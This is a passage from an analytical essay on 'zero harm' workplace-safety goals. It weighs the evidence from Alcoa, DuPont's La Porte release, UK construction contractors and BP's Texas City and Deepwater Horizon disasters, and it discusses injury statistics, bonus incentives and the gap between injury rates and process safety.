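Other figures for the end of O'Neill's tenure range from 0.14 to 0.23. They may differ partly because Alcoa left newly bought plants out of its rate for 2001. By any of these figures, the rate fell by roughly 90% in 13 years.

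The American average fell by 60% over the same period. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different industries and the older one may include people moved to lighter work. If Alcoa's rate had followed the national trend, it would have been about 0.74 in 2000, four times what the company reported.

Unreported injuries could explain part of that gap, since they are common in many industries. They could explain all of it only if Alcoa had left out three of every four lost-workday cases in 2000 while recording every case in 1987. That is hard to believe, because Alcoa's auditors checked its injury records. O'Neill also applied American recording rules at all of Alcoa's plants worldwide, which raised the reported rates at some of them.

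A company can also lower its lost-workday rate by giving injured workers easier tasks. A nurse with a hurt back who works at a desk for a few days loses no workday, and O'Neill himself calls this a "dodge" when hospitals do it. Alcoa reported a recordable injury rate of 1.66 for 2003, about 14 times its lost-workday rate. Its 2002 recordable rate of 2.22 was far from zero and close to today's average for American private industry, though it was probably good for a metals company at the time.

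Deaths are harder to hide or reclassify than injuries. According to Burkus, a worker died at an Alcoa plant in Arizona about six months after O'Neill took over. In his interviews, O'Neill gives injury rates and market values for his years at Alcoa, but no total for deaths. The company began a special effort to eliminate deaths in 2001, so they had clearly not stopped by the time he left.

Four people died at Alcoa in 2003, when its injury rates were the lowest they had ever been. Alcoa reported three deaths in 2004 and, according to its *2005 Sustainability Highlights*, six in 2005. In 2006 the share of sites without a lost workday rose from 61.5% to 82.3%, but six people again died. Five people died in each of the next two years. A modest improvement might not show in numbers this small, but the deaths don't fit the impression that Alcoa had almost eliminated danger.

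Nine of the 15 people who died in 2004–2006 were contractors. O'Rourke says that Alcoa's injury rates included contractors, so leaving them out can't explain why the rates looked so much better than the death toll.

The risk of death does seem to have fallen later. Alcoa reported going 811 days without a death between 2012 and 2014. It had averaged nearly five deaths a year from 2003 to 2008. Its workforce was now less than half as large, but at the same risk per worker it could have expected about five deaths in those 811 days, and the chance of none would have been below 1%. Five people then died in 2015. The company split in two in 2016, and the part that kept the name Alcoa had no deaths in 2018.

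### Did safety make Alcoa rich?

According to MIT Sloan Management Review (2024), O'Neill's safety drive lowered production costs, improved quality and greatly increased productivity. The suggested explanation is plausible. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand the manufacturing process and control it tightly, which should also reduce waste and breakdowns.

The usual evidence is the growth in Alcoa's market value. EHS Today reports that it rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000, while O'Neill told PSNet that it rose from $4 billion to $36 billion. Both accounts imply about a ninefold increase. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose more than fivefold over the same years, so the general rise in share prices can account for most of Alcoa's growth.

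Alcoa also grew by buying the aluminium industries of Spain, Italy and Hungary, and later its large competitors Alumax and Reynolds. A company that pays for such purchases with new shares increases its market value without making its existing shares worth more. Harvard Gazette's *Treasury secretary talks values at HBS* (2002) reports an eightfold gain for shareholders. That would be more impressive than growth in market value, but it still wouldn't show how much of the gain came from safety rather than from aluminium prices, acquisitions or O'Neill's other decisions.

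O'Neill threatened to fire any manager who brought him an analysis of what safety did for profits, because he wanted workers to believe that he cared about them for their own sake. This probably helped him win their trust, but it also discouraged the people with the best data from doing the study needed to test whether safety raised profits.

### DuPont's goal and its consultants

DuPont began as a gunpowder maker in 1802, and its interest in safety grew out of explosions at its own mills. *DuPont*, a case study of the company's modern "zero" targets, describes how Paul Tebo, its vice president for safety, health and environment, promoted eliminating all injuries, illnesses, incidents, wastes and emissions under the slogan "The goal is zero". DuPont's *Enhancing Safety and Transparency* uses a later version, "Commitment to Zero".

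DuPont had sold safety advice to others since 1968. In the 1990s it set up a team to find out why some of its plants had many more injuries than others. The team concluded that the safest plants had a distinctive culture. With Verlon Bradley, a plant manager, it drew the Bradley Curve, which shows injuries falling as safety culture grows stronger. DuPont's consultants began using the curve with clients in 1995. They later added a survey of 24 multiple-choice questions, and a site that scored 80 or more counted as "World Class". In 2010 the consultancy became part of a new business, DuPont Sustainable Solutions, according to IEN Europe's *Newly Founded DuPont Sustainable Solutions* (2010). ISHN's *DuPont Sustainable Solutions to become independent consulting firm* (2019) reports the plan to separate it from DuPont.

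DuPont found that sites with higher survey scores had lower recordable injury rates. This correlation does not prove that a stronger culture prevented injuries, because people who see few injuries will naturally rate their site's safety highly. The survey also left out process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases in hazardous plants.

### Four deaths at La Porte

DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, scored "World Class" in 2012. Early on 15 November 2014, almost 11 tonnes of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from the plant's insecticide unit. Three operators and a shift supervisor died. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, explained what happened in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

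Water had entered a methyl mercaptan supply pipe and formed an ice-like plug in cold weather. Workers ran hot water over the pipe to clear it. The chemical expands when heated, so they opened valves to let it escape into a waste-gas pipe. When the plug cleared, liquid methyl mercaptan poured into that pipe.

Workers who noticed the high pressure there did not know the cause. Liquid had often collected in the waste-gas pipe because of a badly designed connection to an incinerator that DuPont had added in 2011. The plant had given operators daily instructions to drain the liquid inside the building, with no extra breathing protection, instead of correcting the design. The workers opened the drains as usual, and methyl mercaptan came out.

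The board blamed flawed engineering design and a lack of adequate safeguards. About five years earlier, DuPont's auditors had identified the building's ventilation as a concern. Neither rooftop fan was working that night. One had been broken since June, and the other had been waiting nearly a month for an "urgent" repair. The release was so large that working fans probably could not have kept the air breathable. The gas detectors were set to 25 parts per million, above the legal ceiling of 10, and gave no warning inside the building. They had set off 32 alarms in the control room over the previous 17 hours, which some staff attributed to the work on the blocked pipe.

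This was the third fatal DuPont accident in five years that the board had investigated. In 2013, between the second and third accidents, the National Safety Council gave the company an award for its safety work.

La Porte also tied workers' bonuses to the number of injuries they reported. In 2014 each reported injury reduced the group's bonus by 5%, up to half, and the formula included no measure of process safety. The board concluded that the scheme may have discouraged reporting but did not establish that it had. Four months before the release, a supervisor had said, "We spend more time on driving incidents down, to keep the number down."

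The board criticized La Porte for never formally assessing its process safety culture, although DuPont's own standard recommended this and an earlier refinery disaster had shown the danger of relying on injury rates. It did not blame the zero goal for the deaths. A plant with no such goal could have had the same waste-gas pipe. The insecticide unit never reopened. DuPont changed the bonus scheme in 2015 and added questions about process safety to its survey in 2017.

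### The goal and what came with it

Both companies aimed for zero, but they responded differently to reported hazards. In O'Neill's story, a phone call got a conveyor repaired overnight, while an urgent repair at La Porte waited for weeks. An Alcoa manager could lose his job for hiding injuries. At La Porte, reporting an injury cost a worker's colleagues money. This suggests that reporting, authority and money did more for safety than the goal of zero. In 1965, the Defense Department similarly found that the most lasting gains from Zero Defects came from fixing the causes of error that workers reported.

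But the contrast is not a fair test. O'Neill chose the conveyor story because it ended well, and the board examined La Porte because four people had died there. If the same investigators had inspected an Alcoa plant after one of the deaths in 2006, they might have found overdue repairs there too.

O'Neill's best argument for a goal of zero is that Alcoa was already doing better than average, so managers could have stopped improving if their target had been based on the rest of the industry. He also said that zero was the only legitimate goal, since nobody would volunteer to be the one person hurt each year. A goal of zero makes it easier to defend a rule that managers must fix every hazard immediately, whatever the budget. But a less absolute target could also have kept pressure on managers. Alcoa's injury rate fell by about a sixth a year from 1987 to 2000, so a standing order to cut the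 rate by a sixth each year would have required the same reductions.

Because the numbers mattered so much, people were also tempted to falsify them. Some years after O'Neill left, a promising general manager in Australia told his safety manager not to report every incident, because the reports would look bad. Alcoa's checks caught this only because the safety manager took the risk of calling the company's anonymous hotline. An investigator then found 52 unreported incidents, four of them serious enough to count as recordable, and Alcoa dismissed the general manager.

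Alcoa's experience in Russia is better evidence about its methods because it concerns deaths. In 2005 the company bought two plants that had together averaged five deaths a year for 50 years, O'Rourke says in strategy+business' *The Thought Leader Interview*. It removed 40,000 tons of scrap steel in four months, identified 4,000 serious hazards in the first year and gave everyone safety equipment and training. One of the plants, Samara, had no deaths in 2006, and by 2012 neither plant had had one for years. At the old rate, the chance of even two years without a death at either plant would be about 1 in 22,000. The workforce had shrunk by almost half, which explains some of the improvement but far from all of it. Alcoa also spent more than $787 million upgrading the plants, so their record is good evidence that the combined changes worked, but only weak evidence for the effect of the goal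 alone.

Alcoa and DuPont can't show what zero goals usually do, because firms whose goals failed rarely become case studies. Alcoa is less open to this objection than it seems, because its lost-workday rate fell by more than three quarters between 1992 and 2000, after it had become a case study. Harvard Business School published a case on safety at one of its plants in 1991, and Harvard Kennedy School's *Vision and Strategy* (1992) examined O'Neill's leadership.

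Large drops in injury rates were also common at other companies. A Conference Board (2003) survey of leading American companies found that lost-time injury rates fell by more than 40% on average between 1999 and 2002, while recordable rates fell by 23%. Lost-time rates may have fallen more because companies prevented the worst injuries first, or because they became better at finding light work for injured people.

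## Zero harm in construction: moral commitment or numerical target

At Alcoa, O'Neill could explain in person what he meant by zero and replace managers who ignored it. A British building contractor has less control because subcontractors do much of the work and the people on a site change from month to month. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) describes how large contractors nonetheless advertise zero-harm programmes on their hoardings and websites. Researchers disagree about whether these programmes express a lasting commitment or a numerical target, and whether they make sites safer.

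### Zero as a commitment

Gerard Zwetsloot of TNO, a Dutch research institute, is the main academic defender of zero as a commitment. In 2013 he and his colleagues urged safety researchers to take the zero accident vision seriously. In *Success factors for the implementation of a Zero Accident Vision (ZAV)*, Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2015) define it as the view that preventing all accidents, or at least all serious ones, is possible and useful, together with a long-term ambition to do so. On this view, minor accidents and near misses will continue, and the company should learn from them. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) extend the vision to illness and wellbeing, and describe its implementation as a process rather than a target.

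The 2015 report contrasts this vision with "traditional safety management". Traditional managers regard zero as an unrealistic goal, compare their firm with others by counting lost-time injuries, and treat incidents as failures. Managers who adopt the vision see zero as a journey, compare good practices instead of injury counts, and treat incidents as opportunities to learn.

The comparison is unfairly favourable to zero harm. In it, traditional managers see safety as a cost and workers' behaviour as part of the problem, views that plenty of managers without a zero goal would deny holding. A company could also adopt nearly everything on the zero-harm side, such as involving workers in decisions and learning from other firms, without mentioning zero.

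### A survey of 27 committed companies

Zwetsloot and his colleagues studied 27 companies that had adopted the vision or something close to it. The companies were in Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. Thirteen were manufacturers, seven were construction companies and seven were other organisations. Altogether, 8,819 managers and workers filled in a questionnaire, rating their agreement with statements about commitment, communication, safety culture, learning and resilience. The researchers also interviewed people at 22 of the companies and held a workshop in each country.

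All 27 companies scored highly on commitment. For 20 of the 71 usable questions, the researchers could compare workers' answers with a database of more than 200 other companies and sites. Workers at the 27 companies gave better answers to all 11 questions about their managers, such as whether managers put safety first under production pressure and looked for causes rather than someone to blame. Their answers to the nine questions about their own work teams were not consistently better.

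This pattern is some evidence against the claim that a zero goal changes how everyone works, because we would then expect some difference within the teams too. A simpler explanation, that good managers are more likely to adopt a zero goal, fits the pattern at least as well.

The way the researchers recruited companies makes it hard to draw conclusions from the study. Each national team chose three to five companies that were convenient to study, and the companies then influenced who answered the questionnaire. Some invited all their staff, while others stopped once they had 40 completed forms, so the overall response rate is unknown. A company whose workers didn't take zero harm seriously was unlikely to volunteer. The main sponsor, the German Social Accident Insurance, had already committed itself to Vision Zero.

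The study also had no comparison group chosen for lacking a zero goal, no earlier survey of the same companies and no reliable accident figures to compare with the answers. Zwetsloot and colleagues admit all this and call their conclusions "not definitive", yet they also say that the high commitment scores strongly support the vision. The companies were chosen because they were committed, so high scores are to be expected. The journal version, *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning* (2017), concentrates on how companies carry out the vision, a question better suited to the data.

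Several of the companies belonged to national networks that exchange methods, such as Finland's Zero Accident Forum. The International Social Security Association (ISSA) promotes Vision Zero at work worldwide and has published "leading indicators", which measure what a company does before anyone gets hurt. *Evaluation of ISSA proactive leading indicators for safety, health and well-being* assesses these indicators using methods that weigh several criteria at once. Such methods can help a company choose between indicators, but they don't test whether using the indicators prevents accidents.

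Falling accident rates among members of a zero-harm network would not show that zero-harm commitments prevent accidents, because firms that already take safety seriously are more likely to join. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, supports its account of zero strategies at work by citing the halving of Swedish road deaths since 2000, but that fall is poor evidence about workplaces.

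### Why keep the number?

Fred Sherratt, who has studied zero programmes on British sites, found that the goal may strengthen some people's commitment to safety, while others become detached because they think zero is unattainable in such a dangerous industry. According to a TWinFM summary of research from Anglia Ruskin University, where Sherratt then worked, workers often feel that zero is unachievable, and contractors' emphasis on measurement doesn't match what workers understand by zero. Fieldwork like this is good at uncovering both reactions, but it can't show which is more common or whether either changes the number of injuries.

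In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty ask Zwetsloot why a company shouldn't aim for zero accidents if all accidents are preventable, and why the name should keep a number if zero isn't a target. They suggest that advocates could avoid the argument by calling the approach "Innovative Safety". They also complain that the vision is increasingly expressed in boardroom language about mindsets and leadership, and that companies can use it to build a "Brand Zero" without having to change much on site.

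The first half of the dilemma has an answer, because a company can investigate each accident as preventable and still expect some next year, just as a publisher expects a few misprints in a long book. The second half is harder to answer, because a site manager who must report monthly injury figures will probably treat zero as a target. Sherratt and Dainty are right that a safety policy that people misunderstand so easily has a practical defect.

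They also point to an aluminium smelter in New Zealand that advocates present as a success for the vision. The case study attributes this success to persistent use of the "hierarchy of control", a standard ranking of safety measures that puts removing a hazard first and protective equipment last. The smelter did have zero as its goal, so the example gives some support to zero as a target. It gives rather less support to the idea that the vision depends on a new kind of management, because the hierarchy of control is traditional safety management.

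### Dekker and the promise of salvation

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University, thinks that promising zero harm can make injured people worse off. Dekker, Long and Wybo (2015), in *Zero vision and a Western salvation narrative*, trace the idea of a world without suffering through Western religious thought. Augustine explained suffering as the just result of bad human choices, and Calvin relied heavily on him. The sociologist Max Weber later described a Protestant ethic in which success through hard work was a sign of salvation. A company that inherits this outlook and promises a workplace without injuries will tend to see an injured worker as someone who chose badly or did not try hard enough.

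In one example, a food warehouse with 150 workers gave everyone a prize, such as a $50 gift certificate, for each month that nobody reported an injury. Management later required anyone who reported one to wear a fluorescent orange vest for a week, so that colleagues could see whose report had lost them their prizes. In another case, the safety manager of an American construction contractor concealed injuries at a power utility between 2004 and 2006. The contractor did not promptly record more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and collected $2.5 million in safety bonuses. The manager went to prison for six and a half years.

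Both stories are appalling, but they are evidence against paying people for low injury counts. Dekker and colleagues do not say that either company had adopted a zero accident vision, and Zwetsloot would condemn both schemes. The religious history is also a weak objection, because a belief can have religious origins and still be sound. Dekker and colleagues present it as only one of several possible histories.

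A zero goal need not lead a company to blame its workers, since Sweden's Vision Zero places the final responsibility on system designers.

It may still do so in practice. *The corporate quest for zero accidents* is a case study of Tata Steel in the Netherlands, whose zero vision was supposed to direct attention to the root causes of unsafe situations instead of individual error. The company's safety policy nonetheless concentrated on employees' behaviour, and several managers insisted on punishing unsafe acts. The study suggests that the ambition to eliminate every accident partly encouraged this, and that punishment could make the ambition harder to achieve. This is better evidence for Dekker's worry than the orange vest, because Tata had adopted the vision in the form its advocates recommend. Tata is only one company, though, and workers in Zwetsloot's survey rated their employers above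 the database average for fair treatment after accidents.

Dekker and colleagues would prefer companies to commit to relieving the suffering that accidents cause. This includes the suffering of "second victims", workers who feel guilty about an accident that hurt or killed somebody else. Psychological first aid and follow-up for these workers are well developed, but many industries don't offer them, partly, they think, because managers are preoccupied with eliminating the causes of suffering. This humane proposal doesn't compete much with prevention, since it is meant for the harm that remains after a company has taken every safety measure it knows it should.

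### Twenty contractors compared

Sherratt and Dainty (2017) tried to settle part of the argument with accident figures in *UK construction safety*. They read the websites of the 20 largest British contractors by turnover to see which had adopted any form of zero safety. Nine of them had. They then compared the two groups using official accident data for 2011–12 to 2014–15, counting deaths and the serious injuries classed in the regulations as "major" or, since 2013, "specified". They divided the totals by turnover because the nine firms did more work.

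The figures are as reported in Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critical review by a British firm of accident investigators. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Nine firms with a zero goal | Eleven firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major or specified injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and such injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |
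| Turnover implied by these rates | about £31 billion | about £22.5 billion |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a worker was "marginally more likely" to have a serious accident on a large site run by a contractor with a zero programme. They called this a zero paradox and urged caution about it. Dekker thought they had controlled for other influences about as well as anyone could in a study of real companies.

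The split of four deaths to none is weak evidence against zero targets, though it looks like the most damaging result. The nine firms had about 58% of the combined turnover. If the risk of death per pound of turnover was the same at every firm, the chance that all four deaths would occur at those nine is 0.58⁴, or 11%. Neucom believes that three of the four people worked for one contractor, Laing O'Rourke. If so, the deaths mostly compare Laing O'Rourke with everyone else.

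The serious injuries are numerous enough to say more. With 218 cases in one group (including the deaths) and 135 in the other, the ratio between the two rates and its 95% range are approximately:

ratio = 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

range = 1.17 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/218 + 1/135)) ≈ 0.94 to 1.45

The firms with a zero goal could therefore have had a rate anywhere from 6% lower to 45% higher than the others. If there was no real difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in six. The range should be wider, because the published rates are whole numbers and firms differ for many reasons besides their safety slogans. So the study doesn't show that a zero goal makes sites more dangerous, but it does count against claims of a large benefit. If a zero goal cut serious injuries by a quarter, the nine firms should have had a clearly lower rate than the others, unless their work was more dangerous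 to begin with.

Turnover is a crude measure of how much risky work a construction firm does, since a company that fits out expensive offices takes in more money per hour of labour than one that demolishes them. Hours worked would have been a better basis for comparing firms. It is also uncertain whether zero goals affect accident records or the reverse, because a contractor with a bad record has more reason to announce a zero goal.

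### Did the nine firms practise zero harm?

Neucom mainly objects that a company's website is weak evidence of what happens on its building sites. Sherratt and Dainty did not inspect sites, so they could not know whether any of the nine firms had put its goal into practice. The safety director of one major contractor told a trade magazine that the company's version of zero harm was window dressing for clients, while it concentrated on what it considered the major risks. Sherratt and Dainty would count such a firm as a zero firm.

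This criticism is fair, but it matters more for some questions than for others. If some of the nine firms ignored their own goal, the comparison would tend to hide any benefit the others gained, but it would not easily make a benefit look like harm. The average result for firms that announced a zero goal is also useful to a board deciding whether to announce one, even if some of those firms did nothing else.

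Neucom also argues that Laing O'Rourke belongs among the firms without a zero goal. The company had launched its Mission Zero in 2010, but its director of health and safety, John Green, rejected the idea. In October 2014 a man died at a factory the group owned when he fell from a working platform and three freestanding concrete panels, one weighing 11 tons, toppled onto him. The judge blamed two of the group's companies for failing to provide a safe place or system of work, and fined them £2.5 million in total. Moving Laing O'Rourke would leave one death among the firms with a zero goal and three among the rest.

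That correction is less convincing than the original objection. Neucom reclassifies the company partly because of the failures that killed people there. If a fatal accident counts as proof that a firm was not really practising zero harm, firms that practise it will always look safe. Arguments about which American cities truly carried out Vision Zero use the same circular reasoning. For a fair correction, someone would have to judge all 20 firms' site practice without knowing their accident records, then move each reclassified firm's turnover and injuries to its new group along with its deaths.

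Neucom favours an organisation-wide commitment to a "suitably defined" zero, supported by effective risk management, but gives no accident figures for companies that have made such a commitment.

### From Mission Zero to "safety differently"

Laing O'Rourke is the best-known British contractor to have moved away from zero-harm targets. Green said that safety was "broken" because deaths and serious injuries in construction had not improved for 15 years, and that a low rate of minor accidents did not help predict the next major one. He adopted Dekker's approach, called "safety differently", which treats workers as a source of solutions and focuses more on the risks that can kill.

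*World’s 3rd Largest Construction Company Dumps Zero Mantra*, a post on a blog hostile to zero-harm goals, lists the objections Green faced. Dropping the goal might mean accepting some harm to the workforce. Clients who expected a zero goal and injury statistics might reject a contractor without them, and minor accidents might increase once the company stopped measuring them. The objection about clients helps to explain why companies still display zero slogans on hoardings even where safety managers doubt them. Green hoped that in 20 or 30 years someone would denounce "safety differently" as outdated.

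Neither Green nor his critics could cite a measured result. Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace ‘Safety Differently’?* reported that the ideas were established at Laing O'Rourke but had had limited impact on the rest of the industry. Sherratt and Raiden, in *Taking a New View for Researching Occupational Safety in Construction*, cite a 2020 review that found no peer-reviewed evidence on whether any part of this "New View" of safety works in practice. They think this may be because the approach is new to construction. In 2017 Sherratt and Dainty had said that nobody should present zero as the way forward without evidence that safety works "because of and not in spite of zero", and the New View also lacks evidence of that kind.

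A single contractor would struggle to run the test using deaths. At the latest British rate of 1.23 deaths a year per 100,000 construction workers, a firm with 10,000 workers would expect one death about every eight years, so it could wait decades to learn whether a new policy had halved the risk. It would do better to compare serious injuries, or to inspect how well sites control their deadliest hazards. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues observe in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* that people increasingly define safety as the capacity to control critical hazards rather than the absence of harm.

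Large British firms have also changed how they talk about mistakes, and Sherratt and Raiden describe a "no blame culture" as commonplace among them. Such a culture should encourage workers to report incidents. A contractor can promise not to blame people and still display "zero harm" on its hoardings, so zero as a moral commitment and zero as a numerical target probably coexist on many sites. The count that found nine of the top 20 firms using zero is now about a decade old.

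### British construction deaths up to 2026

Deaths in British construction have recently fallen. *Construction deaths halve in two years* (Clark, 2026) reports that 25 workers died in the year to March 2026, compared with 35 the year before and 51 in 2023/24. The latest figure is provisional. *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (HSE, 2026), from the national safety regulator, warns that chance affects each year's count and gives an average of 37 deaths a year over the past five years. If the risk had been the same throughout those years, the chance of so few deaths in the last one would be less than 2%, so some of the fall is probably real.

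Zero goals are unlikely to explain the fall in deaths in British construction. Large contractors have used them for well over a decade, and for most of that time deaths hardly changed. *Contemporary Safety Practices and Zero Fatalities Success Factors* (2024) gives an average of 38 deaths a year for 2010 to 2022, almost the same as the latest five-year average. The large improvement began earlier. Sherratt and Raiden put the yearly death rate at 9.3 per 100,000 workers for 1987/88 and only 1.63 for 2021/22, and they credit traditional safety management with much of that fall.

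The regulator publishes these deaths by industry, so the figures can't be used to compare contractors that had zero goals with those that didn't in 2025/26. Over the past five years, the average death rate in construction was about five times that of all industries. Falls from height caused more than half of the deaths, an average of 19 a year. Self-employment is especially common in construction, and self-employed people in the industry generally have a higher death rate than employees. A large contractor's zero goal can do little to protect a self-employed roofer repairing a house.

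## Low injury rates before major accidents

Most construction deaths happen one at a time, but a refinery or an offshore drilling rig can go for years with few injuries and then have an accident that kills a dozen people in minutes. BP had two such accidents, at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, both after years of low injury rates. The rates were low because they measured everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, while the danger came from failures in process safety, which can cause fires and explosions.

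### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The control system showed 2.4 metres of liquid when the level had reached 48 metres. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured 180 people. Those killed were in and around temporary offices, some only 37 metres from the base of the stack.

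The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the site's injury rate as very low. In July 2004, managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance might be the best ever. On the day of the explosion, the contractors had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record, according to Process Engineering's *Beware of safety awards*.

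Process safety had been getting worse. Losses of containment, in which oil, gas or chemicals escape from equipment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Chance alone would typically change such a count by about 20. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. The site's business plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

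BP paid bonuses for low injury rates and cost savings. In the 2003–2004 bonus scheme, costs counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this rate left out deaths, and BP increased the site's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004. The refinery closed 95% of its process safety actions in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager in charge said the share had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

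BP's own studies and audits had repeatedly described the danger at Texas City, so the injury rate did not entirely hide it. The refinery's process safety manager co-wrote a 2004 article warning that days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. But BP's vice president for refining safety said executives had considered intervening further and decided against it because injury rates had improved. Money mattered at least as much as the injury rate. BP ordered the refinery to cut its 2005 capital spending by 25%, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of the cut.

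BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007, quoted by Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal). It also found "material deficiencies" at all five of BP's American refineries, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007).

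### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean. Eleven people died. The crew had been preparing to seal the well and leave it for later use. They misread a pressure test, replaced drilling mud with lighter seawater, and noticed too late that oil and gas were flowing up the well.

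Executives from both companies were on board that day. According to NASA's *February Is For Remembrance*, they had come to praise the crew for seven years without a lost-time injury and to check for everyday hazards found on other rigs. BP was also a finalist for a safety award from the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces BP's internal safety figures for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009. The recordable injury rate was 0.9 for BP's own staff and 0.54 for contractors, well below the average for American private industry, and nobody had died. BP also tracked some aspects of process safety, counting 28 losses of containment. But three measures that might have given early warning had no figures: overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risks,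 and the follow-up to those assessments. BP's figures also left out well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well.

On 8 March, six weeks before the Macondo blowout, the crew was slow to respond to a kick in the well. Neither BP nor Transocean investigated what this meant for safety. Both companies had also had earlier near misses with useful lessons for Macondo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

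Transocean required every worker on the rig to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. The cards mostly covered visible matters such as missing safety glasses. Workers told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they had seen people lose their jobs over a card, and that people at safety meetings discussed how many cards came in, not what was on them.

In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the blowout was preventable and traced most of the mistakes to management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the company that cemented the well. It also criticised the regulator and doubted the safety culture of the whole industry. The Chemical Safety Board put more emphasis on measurement, arguing that injury trends were the wrong way to judge whether the barriers against a major accident still worked. The two explanations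 are compatible, since managers choose what to measure. In 2011 Transocean told shareholders that it had achieved "an exemplary statistical safety record" in 2010 despite the deaths, and it paid its executives safety bonuses.

### Was the zero goal to blame?

BP's stated goals were no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment, and Transocean's was an incident-free workplace. But the evidence that these zero goals caused either accident is weak. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists four organisational causes at Texas City: a lack of reporting and learning, too little attention to major hazards, ineffective leadership, and reorganisations whose effect on safety nobody had properly assessed. A company that aimed only to cut injuries by 10% a year could have made the same four mistakes and been just as reassured by a falling injury rate.

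The Baker Panel did not object to ambitious goals. Its report opens by stating that process safety accidents can be prevented. One panel member, Paul Tebo, had promoted "The goal is zero" at DuPont long before the four deaths at the company's La Porte plant.

After a 2004 review found that people at Texas City were not always following safety rules, BP managers announced "zero tolerance" for deliberate rule-breaking and used punishment more often. This put pressure on workers but left the vent stack unchanged. Following Sweden's Vision Zero would have meant changing the stack first.

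### Do minor and fatal injuries move together?

Other major accidents have also followed good injury records. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives these examples, among others.

| Accident | Harm | Earlier injury record |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips chemical plant, Texas, 1989 | 23 dead | Several million hours without a lost-time injury |
| Valero refinery, Texas, 2007 | 4 seriously burned | Low recordable rate |
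| Bayer chemical plant, West Virginia, 2008 | 2 dead, 8 injured | Low recordable rate |
| Tesoro refinery, Washington State, 2010 | 7 dead | National safety award a few weeks before |

A list like this can't show that a low injury rate is a bad sign. Many refineries have low rates and most never explode, so some explosions will follow good records even if the two are unrelated. Testing for a connection would require comparing how often major accidents happen at plants with low and high injury rates.

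Safety managers had a reason to expect a connection between minor injuries and major accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many people concluded that reducing minor injuries would reduce major ones in proportion. That follows only if the ratio is fixed and both kinds of injury have the same causes.

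Finnish construction figures contradict a fixed ratio between minor and fatal accidents. Saloniemi and Oksanen's *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998) found that between 1977 and 1991, years with lower recorded accident rates tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of about −0.8. This doesn't show that preventing minor injuries causes deaths, because there are only fifteen yearly figures and any two rates that drift in opposite directions will correlate strongly. Changes in how many minor accidents employers reported could also have produced the pattern.

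American statistics show the same pattern, though less strongly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the recordable rate in private industry fell 73% between 1992 and 2023, from 8.9 to 2.4. The rate of fatal injuries fell by about a third, from 5.2 to 3.5 per 100,000 workers. If the ratio of deaths to recordable injuries had stayed constant, the death rate would have fallen to 1.4. The comparison is rough because the rules for recording injuries and the method for calculating the death rate both changed during that period.

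Linda Bellamy found a more useful version of Heinrich's idea in a 2015 study of about 23,000 serious accidents in the Netherlands. The ratio of deaths to lesser injuries varied greatly between hazards, but minor and fatal accidents involving the same hazard often had the same causes. A company can therefore learn something about fatal falls by investigating a near fall from a roof, but nothing about explosions by investigating a cut finger.

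The risk of routine injuries and the risk of a major accident can move in opposite directions without anyone noticing. Suppose a plant records ten injuries a year and has a 2% yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. A campaign about gloves and handrails halves the injuries, while postponed maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion to 4%. The expected number of deaths from explosions rises from 0.3 to 0.6 a year. But the plant still has an 82% chance of going five years without an explosion, and during those years its injury record will look better than before.

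### How much of the recordable rate is chance

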